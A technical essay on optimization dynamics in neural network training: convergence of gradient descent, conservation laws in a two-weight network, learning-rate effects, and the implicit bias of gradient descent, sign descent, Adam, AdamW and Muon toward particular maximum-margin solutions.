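# Where training settles: loss landscapes, equilibria and the limits of a single objective

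## What a loss landscape predicts, and when a potential exists

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is the process that sets them. Usually an engineer picks one quantity, the loss, that measures how badly the network does on a collection of examples, and a computer changes the weights in small steps that lower it. The standard picture is a walk downhill. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so the losses form a surface over the space of weights, the loss landscape, and training ends at a low point of that surface. If this picture is right, anyone who knew the landscape could predict where the weights settle and therefore how the trained network behaves. How far this prediction holds depends on the shape of the surface and the size of the steps, and many training methods have no such surface.

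### Descent on a single loss

Write θ for all the weights together and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) collects the slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent steps the other way:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ)

The factor η is the learning rate. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth curve, gradient flow, which solves dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). *SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) points out that gradient descent is the simplest numerical approximation to that curve (Euler's method). It is easier to prove things about the flow than about gradient descent.

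Both stop at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. This may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, usually distinguishes these cases. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface along a set of perpendicular directions. If all are positive, the critical point is a minimum. If any is negative, the loss falls in the corresponding direction. The largest eigenvalue, which is the greatest curvature in any direction, is called the sharpness.

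Gradient flow on a loss cannot go round in circles. By the chain rule,

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −‖∇L‖²

and the right-hand side is negative everywhere except at a critical point. So the loss falls for as long as the weights move. A path that came back to weights it had left would have to arrive with a lower loss than it set out with, and one setting of the weights has only one loss.

Training may fail to converge even when cycles are impossible. The weights may diverge, as they do on L = eˣ, which has no minimum. On certain contrived smooth surfaces, a path can wind endlessly towards a ring of critical points without converging to any one of them. Finite steps can also overshoot. Near a minimum, one step of size η multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, so the displacement grows at every step once λ exceeds 2/η.

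Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, states conditions that exclude all of this. The loss must be twice continuously differentiable and have compact sublevel sets, which means that for any height c the region where the loss is at most c is closed and bounded. It must also either be analytic (equal to its own power series near every point) or have isolated critical points. Finally, the learning rate must lie below 2/M, where M is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, a bound on how fast the gradient changes from place to place. (The literature writes L for this constant.) Gradient descent then converges to a critical point from any start. The core of the proof is a finite-step version of the decrease identity:

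L(θ − η∇L) ≤ L(θ) − η‖∇L‖² (1 − ηM/2)

The bracket is positive when the learning rate is below 2/M, so the loss never rises and the weights never leave the bounded region where they began. M therefore only needs to bound the curvature inside that region. The result still applies to a loss such as x⁴, whose curvature grows without limit, but the permitted learning rate then depends on the starting point.

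Analyticity matters because it guarantees an inequality due to Łojasiewicz. Near a critical point θ*, the slope ‖∇L(θ)‖ is at least m|L(θ) − L(θ*)|ᵃ for some m > 0 and some exponent a < 1. The slope therefore cannot shrink too quickly relative to the remaining decrease in loss, so the whole path has finite length and must converge to a point. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) uses the inequality to derive convergence rates. The distance to the minimum shrinks geometrically if a is at most ½, and only as a power of the number of steps if a is larger.

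Compactness is the condition most open to doubt. Letcher remarks that it mostly holds in machine learning because the function is a loss, but Kranz and colleagues prove otherwise for a broad family of networks. They consider networks with smooth activation functions (the nonlinear functions inside a network's units), such as the logistic function or GELU, fitted to a polynomial of degree two or more. Along any ray, the output of such a network grows at most linearly, so it cannot match the polynomial exactly everywhere, and with enough data it cannot match it exactly on the data either. A large enough network can still come arbitrarily close. The loss then has infimum zero but no minimum, and under gradient flow from a low enough starting loss, the weights go to infinity as the loss goes to zero. Kranz and colleagues also trained small networks on polynomial targets and on MNIST, a standard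 set of handwritten digits, and saw the norm of the weights grow as the loss fell. Those runs used finite, noisy steps, which the theorem does not cover.

The polynomial result does not hold for the ReLU activation, max(0, x), because minima exist there. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights also ensures that a minimum exists in every case. For smooth activations in general, gradient flow either converges to a critical point or diverges to infinity while the loss approaches a limit, so the value of the loss is safer to predict than the position of the weights.

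### Saddles, and which minimum

Convergence to a critical point would be of little use if the point were usually a saddle. The function f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a saddle at the origin. Gradient descent converges to the saddle if it starts exactly on the x-axis. From anywhere else y is nonzero, and near the origin each step multiplies it by roughly 1 + η, so the path moves away from the saddle. A random start has probability zero of landing on the x-axis because the axis has no area. Lee and colleagues proved that a random start also has probability zero of leading to any given strict saddle, meaning a critical point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, provided the learning rate is below 1/M. Their follow-up, *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017), extended the result to whole sets of strict saddles and to several other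 algorithms. Schaeffer and McCalla (2019), in *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points*, raised the limit to 2/M for functions with a well-behaved Hessian. The conclusion also holds for some methods with random steps. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) proves it for stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient on a random batch of examples, and *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) proves it for a method that updates randomly chosen coordinates.

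These theorems don't cover saddles whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, and almost-sure convergence can be slow (*Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, 2018). They also don't predict which minimum training reaches. In *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022) studied networks with one hidden layer in which training changes only the biases (the additive constants), either some or all of them. The landscapes of these networks still have many local minima with higher loss than the global minimum. With high probability, gradient flow avoided the bad ones and ended at a critical point whose loss was close to the best possible. Their simulations of training beyond the biases suggest that it also reaches good critical points but not the global minimum. The landscape therefore narrows the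 set of points where training can settle, and the starting weights do much to determine which one it reaches.

### A test for a potential

All of this assumes that each step follows the gradient of a loss. There may be no such loss when two networks train against each other, or when a reinforcement learning method uses an update that is not a gradient. Each setting of the weights θ still has an average step, and the function that maps weights to average steps is called the update field. Write this field as −F(θ), so that training follows dθ/dt = −F(θ). If F is the gradient of a scalar function φ, then φ is called a potential, and training is descent on φ even if no one chose φ as the objective.

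We can test whether F has a potential by checking whether its Jacobian is symmetric. The Jacobian is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the i-th component of F with respect to the j-th weight. If F = ∇φ, the Jacobian is the Hessian of φ, which is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Conversely, a smooth field with a symmetric Jacobian has a potential if its region is simply connected, meaning that every closed loop can shrink to a point within the region. Without such a condition, the converse can fail. For example, on the plane without its origin, the field (−y, x)/(x² + y²) has a symmetric Jacobian but no potential, because the natural candidate is the angle around the origin, which increases by 2π with every circuit.

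The field F = (2x + y, x + 2y) has a symmetric Jacobian, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so it is the gradient of a potential, φ = x² + xy + y². Descent along F takes the weights to the origin, the minimum of φ.

Now flip one sign: F = (2x + y, −x + 2y). The rows become (2, 1) and (−1, 2), the matrix is no longer symmetric, and no potential exists. The failure also shows up in a sum around a loop. Adding up F along one anticlockwise turn of the unit circle gives −2π, where any gradient would give zero, since a walker who returns to the start has gained no height. Yet descent along this field converges. The squared distance from the origin obeys

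d(x² + y²)/dt = 2x(−2x − y) + 2y(x − 2y) = −4(x² + y²)

because the cross terms cancel. The weights spiral into the origin, turning one radian per unit of time while their distance from it shrinks as e⁻²ᵗ. The spiral is a tight one: in a single full turn the distance falls by a factor of nearly 290,000. With finite steps convergence needs a learning rate below 0.8.

Training can therefore converge without a potential. The function x² + y² is a Lyapunov function for the spiral, a scalar that never rises along the path. A potential's gradient also fixes the direction and speed of every step. Many different fields share the Lyapunov function x² + y², so it doesn't determine whether the path turns. A constant never rises either, so a useful Lyapunov function must fall wherever training is still moving. Letcher's "measure of progress" makes this requirement exact for discrete steps, but some games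 between two learners have no such measure.

*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) writes any Jacobian as the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. In the spiral, the symmetric part, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), pulls inward, and the antisymmetric part, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), produces the rotation.

An asymmetric Jacobian does not always indicate rotation. If we double the learning rate on y alone for the loss x² + xy + y², the field becomes (2x + y, 2x + 4y). This field fails the symmetry test, but the loss still falls at every moment, and rescaling y restores the symmetry. Rescaling can't do this for the spiral, because its Jacobian has the complex eigenvalues 2 ± i and a rescaled gradient has only real ones at a critical point. It is therefore worth checking the coordinates before concluding from a failed test that training has no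 underlying objective.

### What training can settle into

In the familiar case, the weights settle at a point. When they diverge instead, their direction θ/‖θ‖ may still converge, and for many networks this direction determines how the trained system classifies its inputs. *On the gradient conjecture at infinity* (Do, Jentzen and Kuckuck, 2026) proves that the direction always converges, because gradient flow turns through only a finite total angle, if the loss is continuously differentiable and satisfies a technical condition called "definable". This condition allows losses built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms but excludes endless oscillation like that of the sine function. Only a year earlier, Kranz and colleagues had listed the case with exponentials as open. Based on simulations and proofs in special settings, Do and colleagues also hold that most training of deep networks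 appears to diverge. However, training with a penalty on large weights, or with the related technique of weight decay, does not diverge in this way.

When no potential exists, training can approach a cycle. Without its inward pull, the spiral becomes the field (y, −x), whose flow keeps x² + y² constant and circles the origin forever. The position never settles, but its average over time converges to the origin. For some games between learners, theory guarantees only that this average converges. With noise from random batches, the weights keep jittering, but the share of time they spend in each region settles into a stationary distribution.

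In reinforcement learning, the trained system chooses actions by a rule called its policy, usually a probability distribution. The reward is a number that scores the result, and training raises the expected reward rather than lowering a loss, as other training does.

A policy can settle while the weights behind it diverge. Suppose a system with two weights, a and b, chooses action A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(b−a)) and otherwise chooses action B. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. The expected reward is p, which always increases with a − b, so no finite weights maximise it. Under gradient flow from equal weights, a − b reaches about 7.6 by time 1,000. The difference keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of time, but p is already 0.9995 and cannot exceed 1.

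We can therefore ask four questions about any training process, from a network with two weights to the reinforcement learning of a language model. What does training settle into? Does the stated objective predict it? If not, does some other scalar predict it, perhaps one that nobody wrote down? What else determines the outcome?

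## A network with two weights and a whole curve of perfect solutions

The smallest network that leaves training a real choice has one input, one hidden unit without an activation function, and one output. It multiplies its input by a weight x and then by a weight y, so an input z produces the output xyz. Suppose training uses a single example, with input 1 and target 1, and takes half the squared error as the loss:

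L(x, y) = (1 − xy)²/2

The loss is zero wherever xy = 1. These points form a hyperbola, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. The gradient, (y(xy − 1), x(xy − 1)), is zero only on this curve and at the origin, which is a strict saddle. A run that converges will therefore almost certainly end on the curve. Because the loss is the same at every point of the curve, its value cannot be used to predict where on the curve the run will end.

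### What gradient flow conserves

Under gradient flow the weights obey

dx/dt = y(1 − xy),  dy/dt = x(1 − xy)

Multiplying the first equation by 2x and the second by 2y, and then subtracting, gives

d(x² − y²)/dt = 2xy(1 − xy) − 2xy(1 − xy) = 0

The imbalance c = x² − y² keeps its starting value throughout training, so the weights end where the curve x² − y² = c meets xy = 1. Substituting y = 1/x gives x² = (c + √(c² + 4))/2. At any point on xy = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalue 0 along the curve and x² + y² perpendicular to it, so the sharpness at the endpoint is x² + y² = √(c² + 4).

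Starting from (2, 0), the imbalance is 4, and the weights end near (2.06, 0.49) with sharpness 4.47. Starting from (0.5, 0), the imbalance is 0.25, and the weights end near (1.06, 0.94) with sharpness about 2.02. The loss is ½ at both starting points and zero at both endpoints. The lowest sharpness on the curve is 2, at the balanced points (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

The starting weights also determine which branch training reaches. Adding the two equations gives d(x + y)/dt = (x + y)(1 − xy), so x + y never changes sign. If it is positive, the weights end on the positive branch, and if it is zero, they converge to the saddle. The imbalance and the sign of x + y together determine the endpoint exactly, although neither is part of the objective.

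### Finite steps reduce the imbalance

Gradient descent breaks this conservation law. Write r = xy − 1 for the error. One step of size η changes the imbalance to

cₖ₊₁ = (1 − η²rₖ²) cₖ

This identity appears in Hofmann (2026), *The Map Behind the Flow*, and in Gonon, Mușat and colleagues (2026), *Minimal Sharpness and L2 Norm at Stable Learning Rates*. The imbalance shrinks whenever η|r| lies between 0 and √2. Each step changes it by an amount of order η², but a smaller η requires more steps, so the total drift is proportional to η when η is small, as Hofmann shows. The drift also slows as the error shrinks. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) describes a more general version of this slowdown, in which oscillations push gradient descent towards flatter minima more and more weakly as the loss falls.

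With η = 0.5, the run from (2, 0) passes through (2, 1), (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0.75), then settles near (1.46, 0.68). Its final sharpness is 2.61, whereas gradient flow would have reached 4.47. With η = 0.1, the final sharpness is 4.42, so the starting point still almost entirely determines which solution the run reaches.

The learning rate also restricts where the weights can stop, since only minima with sharpness below 2/η attract nearby weights. For η = 0.5 the limit is 4, which rules out the endpoint of gradient flow from (2, 0). Every point on the curve has sharpness of at least 2, so none attracts nearby weights once η exceeds 1. *A Phase Portrait of Gradient Descent on a 1-Hidden Linear Neuron* (2026), by Gonon, Mușat and colleagues, confirms this threshold on a 101 × 101 grid of starting points and finds another at η = 0.5. Above 0.5, the weights cannot approach the curve without jumping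 back and forth across it.

If the weights start very close to a point whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η, the error grows and flips sign at each step. While the error is large, it reduces the imbalance, which lowers the sharpness until the point attracts the weights again and the error dies out. Hofmann calculates that, for a small initial excess, the sharpness ends about as far below 2/η as it began above it.

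To see where runs typically end, Gonon and colleagues trained the network from the points of a 141 × 141 grid that lie within a disc of radius 3 around the origin. The median final sharpness stayed near the minimum of 2 at all the stable learning rates they tested, though the pull towards balance weakened at small ones. Gradient flow from starting points spread evenly over the same disc would give a median of about 3.1. Training from starting points in a square, a diamond or a ring gave similar results to training from the disc.

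This tendency is not a rule for every start. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved exactly which starts converge, apart from a set of zero area. For the two-weight model with η below 1, their condition simplifies to

x² + y² − ηxy < 4/η − η

which describes the inside of an ellipse. Starting from (2, 0), training converges up to a learning rate of about 0.83; from (0.5, 0) it converges up to 1. Near the edge of the ellipse, the outcome is unpredictable. However small a patch one draws around a point on the edge, it contains starts that lead to very unbalanced minima and others that lead to the saddle. Most of these extreme outcomes need a start chosen with perfect precision, but even random starts from the patch can reach any sharpness between 2 and 2/η. Measuring the start more accurately doesn't help. The medians describe typical runs that converge,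 so they are compatible with this result, but they are a poor guide for a start near the edge.

### Learning rates above 1

When η exceeds 1, training no longer settles on the curve of perfect solutions. Hofmann studies the line x = y = s, which gradient descent never leaves. Each step there takes s to s − ηs(s² − 1). For η between 1 and √5 − 1, about 1.236, the weights settle into a cycle of two points. At η = 1.1, s alternates between 0.81 and 1.12, so the network's output on its training example alternates between 0.66 and 1.25. The final function therefore depends on whether training stops after an even or an odd number of steps.

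At η = 1.236 a cycle of four points replaces the cycle of two, and the cycle keeps doubling until about 1.302. Beyond that the motion is chaotic, except in some intervals of η where regular cycles return. The weights keep their sign up to about η = 1.598, above which they can jump between the positive and negative sides, as *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) also reports for the same one-dimensional map. The chaos stays bounded until η = 2, above which almost every starting point on the line diverges.

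The two-point cycle also attracts weights that start slightly off the line. For the chaotic range, Hofmann's evidence that the line attracts nearby weights is partly numerical. Since gradient flow cannot cycle, the cycles and chaos come entirely from the step size.

### Where flat directions come from

The curve exists because multiplying x by a factor α and dividing y by it leaves the product xy unchanged. This symmetry also explains the conservation law. The loss does not change along the direction (x, −y), so the gradient, and therefore the motion of gradient flow, is perpendicular to that direction. Hence x dx/dt − y dy/dt = 0. The left-hand side is half the rate of change of x² − y², so x² − y² stays constant.

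The same argument applies to much larger networks. *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes such symmetries in several common models. A ReLU unit satisfies max(0, αz) = α max(0, z) for positive α, so multiplying its incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. Gradient flow then conserves, for each hidden unit, the sum of the squares of its incoming weights minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. Attention, the component of language models that compares positions in a text, has a similar symmetry because two of its weight matrices affect the comparison only through their product.

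With a penalty on large weights, the initial imbalance between the weights no longer determines where training settles. If we add (λ/2)(x² + y²) to the two-weight loss, the imbalance x² − y² decays as e^(−2λt) under gradient flow.

Flat directions also arise when a network has more weights than data. Fitting n numbers exactly imposes n equations on the p weights, which typically leaves p − n directions free. Moving along these can change the network's output on other inputs. For example, a linear model with output w₁a + w₂b fits the single training example a = b = 1 with target 1 whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Both weights have the same gradient, so gradient flow conserves w₁ − w₂. It takes (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1) to (1.5, −0.5). On the new input a = 1, b = 0, these two models output 0.5 and 1.5.

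In the two-weight network, which solution training reaches doesn't change the function, because the network returns its input unchanged at every point with xy = 1. The choice of solution matters only if something later disturbs the weights, since the same small displacement across the curve raises the loss more where the sharpness is higher. In the linear model, by contrast, the starting point changes the output for every input with a ≠ b.

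### Paths between solutions

The positive and negative branches of the hyperbola are separate. Any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must cross an axis, where xy = 0 and the loss is ½. A second hidden unit removes this barrier. If the two incoming weights are (cos t, sin t) and the outgoing weights have the same values, the output on the training example is cos²t + sin²t = 1, so the loss stays at zero as t runs from 0 to π and every weight changes sign. The straight line between the same endpoints still passes through the origin, where the loss is ½.

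In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues independently found a similar pattern in deep image classifiers. They connected the endpoints of separate training runs with curved paths along which the loss stayed low, although it rose steeply on the straight line between the same endpoints. This property, called mode connectivity, undermined the idea that each run ends in its own isolated valley.

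Later work showed that some straight-line barriers come from the order of a network's hidden units. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, so two similar networks can have very different weights merely because their units are in a different order. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the units of one network to match another's. This removed the barrier between very wide ResNets (image networks with shortcut connections between layers), but a barrier remained between narrower ones. A low-loss path, whether straight or curved, doesn't show that the networks at its ends compute the same function, because low loss only constrains their outputs on the data.

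### How much of the start survives in a ResNet

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network's initial weights still affect its accuracy after training. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the scale of the random initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5 times a common baseline. The main experiment covered every combination of 25 scales, five training methods, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for a total of 6,250 runs, each making 300 passes through the data. From each run they kept the version of the network with the lowest loss on a separate validation set.

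Under stochastic gradient descent with a low initial learning rate of 0.001, the scale of the initial weights strongly affected both the final weights and the function the network learned. With batches of 128 images, training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale, but average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Larger initial weights also led to larger final weights.

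Adam, a method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, reduced the gap in test accuracy from 26.5 percentage points to 4.3 under the same conditions. It also brought the weights to a similar final size from different initial scales.

More training did not erase the memory. The gap was still about 26 points after 5,000 passes with stochastic gradient descent, although this check used only one seed. The reason may be the same as in the two-weight model, where the steps become so small once the error is nearly zero that even many more of them barely move the weights along the flat directions.

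A strong enough penalty on large weights nearly erased the gap. With a learning rate η of 0.01 and batches of 128, a penalty strength λ of 0.001 left a gap of 17.4 points, while 0.005 left 0.9. Das and colleagues relate this to the sum of λη over all steps, which also governs how fast a penalty removes the imbalance in the two-weight model. They roughly estimate this sum at 0.94 for the weaker penalty and 4.7 for the stronger one. They present this as a way to organise the results, since they have no theorem for networks of this kind.

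The low learning rate was chosen to expose the effect. With a standard recipe that combines a learning rate of 0.1, momentum (which carries over part of earlier steps), a weight penalty and randomly altered images, the gap at batch size 128 fell to 0.0 points, with 94.2% test accuracy. That comparison used only the smallest and largest scales.

The experiment also varied only one property of the starting weights. Most layers in these networks normalise their outputs, which cancels the scale of the weights but makes a step of a given size matter less when the weights are large. Part of the gap may therefore reflect slower learning in those layers rather than a choice among equally good solutions. Equal accuracy also doesn't establish that the starting weights have stopped affecting the function, because two networks that both score 94.2% can misclassify different photographs.

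## A classifier whose loss has no lowest point

In the two-weight network, the solutions formed a curve, and at small learning rates the weights converged to a point on it. For many classifiers, no finite weights minimise the loss, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction can converge. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which gives an input x the score w·x and assigns x to the positive or negative class according to the score's sign.

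For a training example with label y = 1 or y = −1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). The loss falls as the score w·x moves further to the correct side of zero, but it never reaches zero. If a line through the origin (a hyperplane in higher dimensions) separates the two classes, then some weight vector u gives every training example a score with the correct sign. Moving the weights along u from any starting point lowers every term of the loss, so the loss has no critical point. The loss tends to zero along u and along every other separating direction, so we can't use its limiting value to predict which direction training will take.

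### One training point and two classifiers

Take a single training point, (3, 1), with a positive label. Its score is m = 3w₁ + w₂, and the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −(3, 1)/(1 + eᵐ)

Every step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of (3, 1) to the weights. The sum of these steps grows without limit, so the starting weights become negligible and the direction of the weights converges to that of (3, 1).

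Sign descent uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount η. Both slopes are negative here, so each step adds (η, η), and the direction of the weights converges to (1, 1). Both methods classify the training point correctly, and both losses go to zero. On the test point (−1, 2), however, the weights (3, 1) give a score of −1 and the weights (1, 1) give a score of 1, so the two methods predict opposite classes even though they use the same model, data and loss.

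### Why gradient descent maximises the margin

The margin of a classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point, which is the smallest value of y w·x/‖w‖ over the training points. With one training point, the margin is largest when w points in the direction of that point, and here it is √10 ≈ 3.16. The direction (1, 1) gives a margin of 2.83.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent tends to the maximum-margin direction on any linearly separable data. After t steps the weights are

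w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector w for which y w·x is at least 1 on every training example. The residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The theorem holds for any starting point if the learning rate is small enough and the loss is smooth and decreasing, with an exponential tail.

Adding a second positive training point, (4, 8), shows how this happens. The vector ŵ is still (0.3, 0.1), which gives the first point a score of 1 and the second a score of 2. When the weights are near ŵ log t, the two points contribute to the gradient in proportion to e^(−log t) = 1/t and e^(−2 log t) = 1/t², respectively. Summed over the training steps, the first point's contribution grows like log t, while the second's approaches a finite total. The second point therefore shifts the weights by a bounded amount, which becomes negligible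 as the weights grow, as does the effect of the initial weights.

On larger datasets, only the examples with the smallest scores keep a lasting influence. These are the support vectors, the training points nearest the boundary. The direction of the weights becomes a combination of these points with no negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin solution.

The loss has an exponential tail, so the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores rise, and the weights grow only as log t. The loss falls as 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the best one shrinks only as 1/log t.

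The one-point example shows how slow this can be. Gradient flow starting from (0, 0.5) at first gives the test point (−1, 2) a positive score. The label changes only when the weights reach (3, 1.5), after about 3,600 units of time, when the loss is already below 0.00003. If the weights start at (0, 1), the label changes at (6, 3), after about 130 million units. Doubling the starting weights roughly squares the part of the waiting time that depends on the score. The starting weights don't affect the limit, but they can determine the test point's label for as long as anyone is likely to train.

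The maximum-margin result also depends on the shape of the loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that the result extends to a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, but not to losses with heavier tails.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without a weight penalty. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the norm of the last layer's weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. The validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Larger weights increase the loss on the remaining mistakes, so the validation loss can rise as the classifier improves. But most of the improvement came before the network had completely fitted the training set. At pass 400, the training error was still 0.07% and the validation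 error had already fallen to 9.1%. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a slowly growing margin keeps improving accuracy.

### The norm that selects the direction

Gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent are all forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given length. They differ in how they measure length. Gradient descent uses the Euclidean norm. Sign descent uses the largest change in any weight (the ℓ∞ norm), so its best step changes every weight by the same amount. Coordinate descent uses the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ₁ norm), so its best step changes only the weight with the steepest slope.

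| Norm | Direction after training on (3, 1) | Score of (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Euclidean | (3, 1) | −1 |
| ℓ∞ | (1, 1) | 1 |

Each method maximises the margin in its own norm. This margin is the smallest value of y w·x over the training examples, divided by that norm of w. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) studied this connection for general norms, and *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) restates its theorem for separable data and the exponential loss.

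A short argument explains why. Let L be the sum of e^(−y w·x) over the training examples, and let the weights move continuously at speed 1 in the chosen norm. Let γ be the best possible margin in that norm, and u a vector of norm 1 that attains it. Moving along u would raise every y w·x at a rate of at least γ, so it would lower L at a rate of at least γL. Steepest descent lowers L at least as fast, and therefore

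L(t) ≤ L(0) e^(−γt)

No single term exceeds the sum, so every y w·x is at least γt − log L(0). The norm of w is at most t plus its starting value. In the limit, the ratio of the smallest y w·x to the norm of w is therefore at least γ. By definition this ratio cannot exceed γ, so it converges to γ.

In this argument, t is the distance travelled. Ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient shrinks, so its distance grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Sign descent with a fixed step size moves the same distance at each step, so its loss on the point (3, 1) falls exponentially.

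The loss is still a Lyapunov function for all these methods when the steps are small enough, but the weights' path depends on the norm. The limiting direction can be predicted from the margin in that norm, a scalar that does not appear in the stated objective. If several directions share the largest margin, as can happen in the ℓ∞ norm, we can conclude from this argument only that the margin converges.

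### Adam and AdamW

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, with a small constant ε added to the root for stability. When the gradient changes slowly and is much larger than ε, this ratio is close to the gradient's sign, so Adam behaves like sign descent.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proved that Adam's ℓ∞ margin converges to the largest possible one for a linear classifier. The theorem assumes separable data, gradients computed on the full dataset and ε = 0. Every component of the first gradient must be nonzero, and Adam's average of squared gradients must have at least as long a memory as its average of gradients. The learning rate must shrink to zero slowly enough that its sum diverges, and it must meet a technical condition that common schedules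 satisfy. With a fixed learning rate, Adam can oscillate. If the learning rate falls as t⁻ᵃ with a < 2/3, the gap between Adam's margin and the largest possible one shrinks at least as fast as t^(−a/2), far faster than the 1/log t of gradient descent.

Setting ε to zero changes the limit. With any positive ε, the gradient eventually becomes much smaller than ε, the denominator becomes nearly constant, and Adam turns into a form of gradient descent, so its final direction is the Euclidean one. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) calculates how long this takes for learning rates that fall as t⁻ᵃ, with a between 1/3 and 1. The steps become gradient-like after a number of iterations that grows as a power of log(1/ε). The classifier reaches a given Euclidean margin, larger than that of any ℓ∞ solution, only after a number of iterations that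 grows as a power of 1/ε. This takes longer because the weights are already large when the steps become gradient-like, so later steps change their direction only slowly.

In the one-point example with ε = 10⁻⁸, a common default, Adam starting from zero initially moves along (1, 1). If the steps are small and the averages track the gradient closely, the label the classifier assigns to (−1, 2) changes only when the loss falls to about 5 × 10⁻²⁹. The ℓ∞ theorem is therefore the better guide to any realistic run, even though it gives the wrong limit for Adam as used in practice.

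Fan and Szepesvári found the same delay in experiments on eight artificial datasets, each with 64 points in 128 dimensions. At ε = 10⁻¹¹, the steps were within about 6% of the gradient direction by the end of the transition, as Fan and Szepesvári defined it, but 83% of the gap between the ℓ∞ and Euclidean solutions remained.

Random batches can also change the outcome. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction when it uses one example per step. Signum, which takes the sign of an averaged gradient, keeps its bias toward the ℓ∞ maximum margin at every batch size.

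AdamW adds weight decay, which multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) proves that if AdamW converges, it converges to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of minimising the loss with a limit on the magnitude of the largest weight. A KKT point is the constrained counterpart of a critical point. The result covers smooth losses and leaves out ε. The limit is 1/λ because Adam's update moves a weight by at most about η and decay shrinks it by ηλ|w|, and these two amounts are equal when |w| = 1/λ.

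On the point (3, 1), sign descent with λ = 0.1 comes to rest at (10, 10). Gradient descent with the same decay minimises the loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² and stops near (1.01, 0.34). Both now have a finite resting point, but they still disagree about (−1, 2). (In networks that normalise their layers, weight decay plays a different role.)

### Muon

Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of numbers. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ contains the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs in certain directions. Without momentum, idealised Muon replaces the gradient UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value.

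Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* that spectral descent (idealised Muon without momentum) maximises the spectral margin of a linear classifier with any number of classes. They assumed separable data and a decreasing learning rate, and later extended the result to Muon with momentum.

Computing UVᵀ exactly takes a lot of computation, so practical Muon approximates it by dividing the gradient by its Frobenius norm (the Euclidean norm of all the entries) plus a constant ε, then applying a fixed polynomial to the singular values five times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that this approximation changes the direction to which the weights converge. Once the gradient is very small, the procedure approximately multiplies it by a constant. The remaining errors have a finite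 sum, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient descent path and converge to the Frobenius maximum-margin direction. The theorem covers linear classifiers with two classes, full batches and a sufficiently small constant learning rate.

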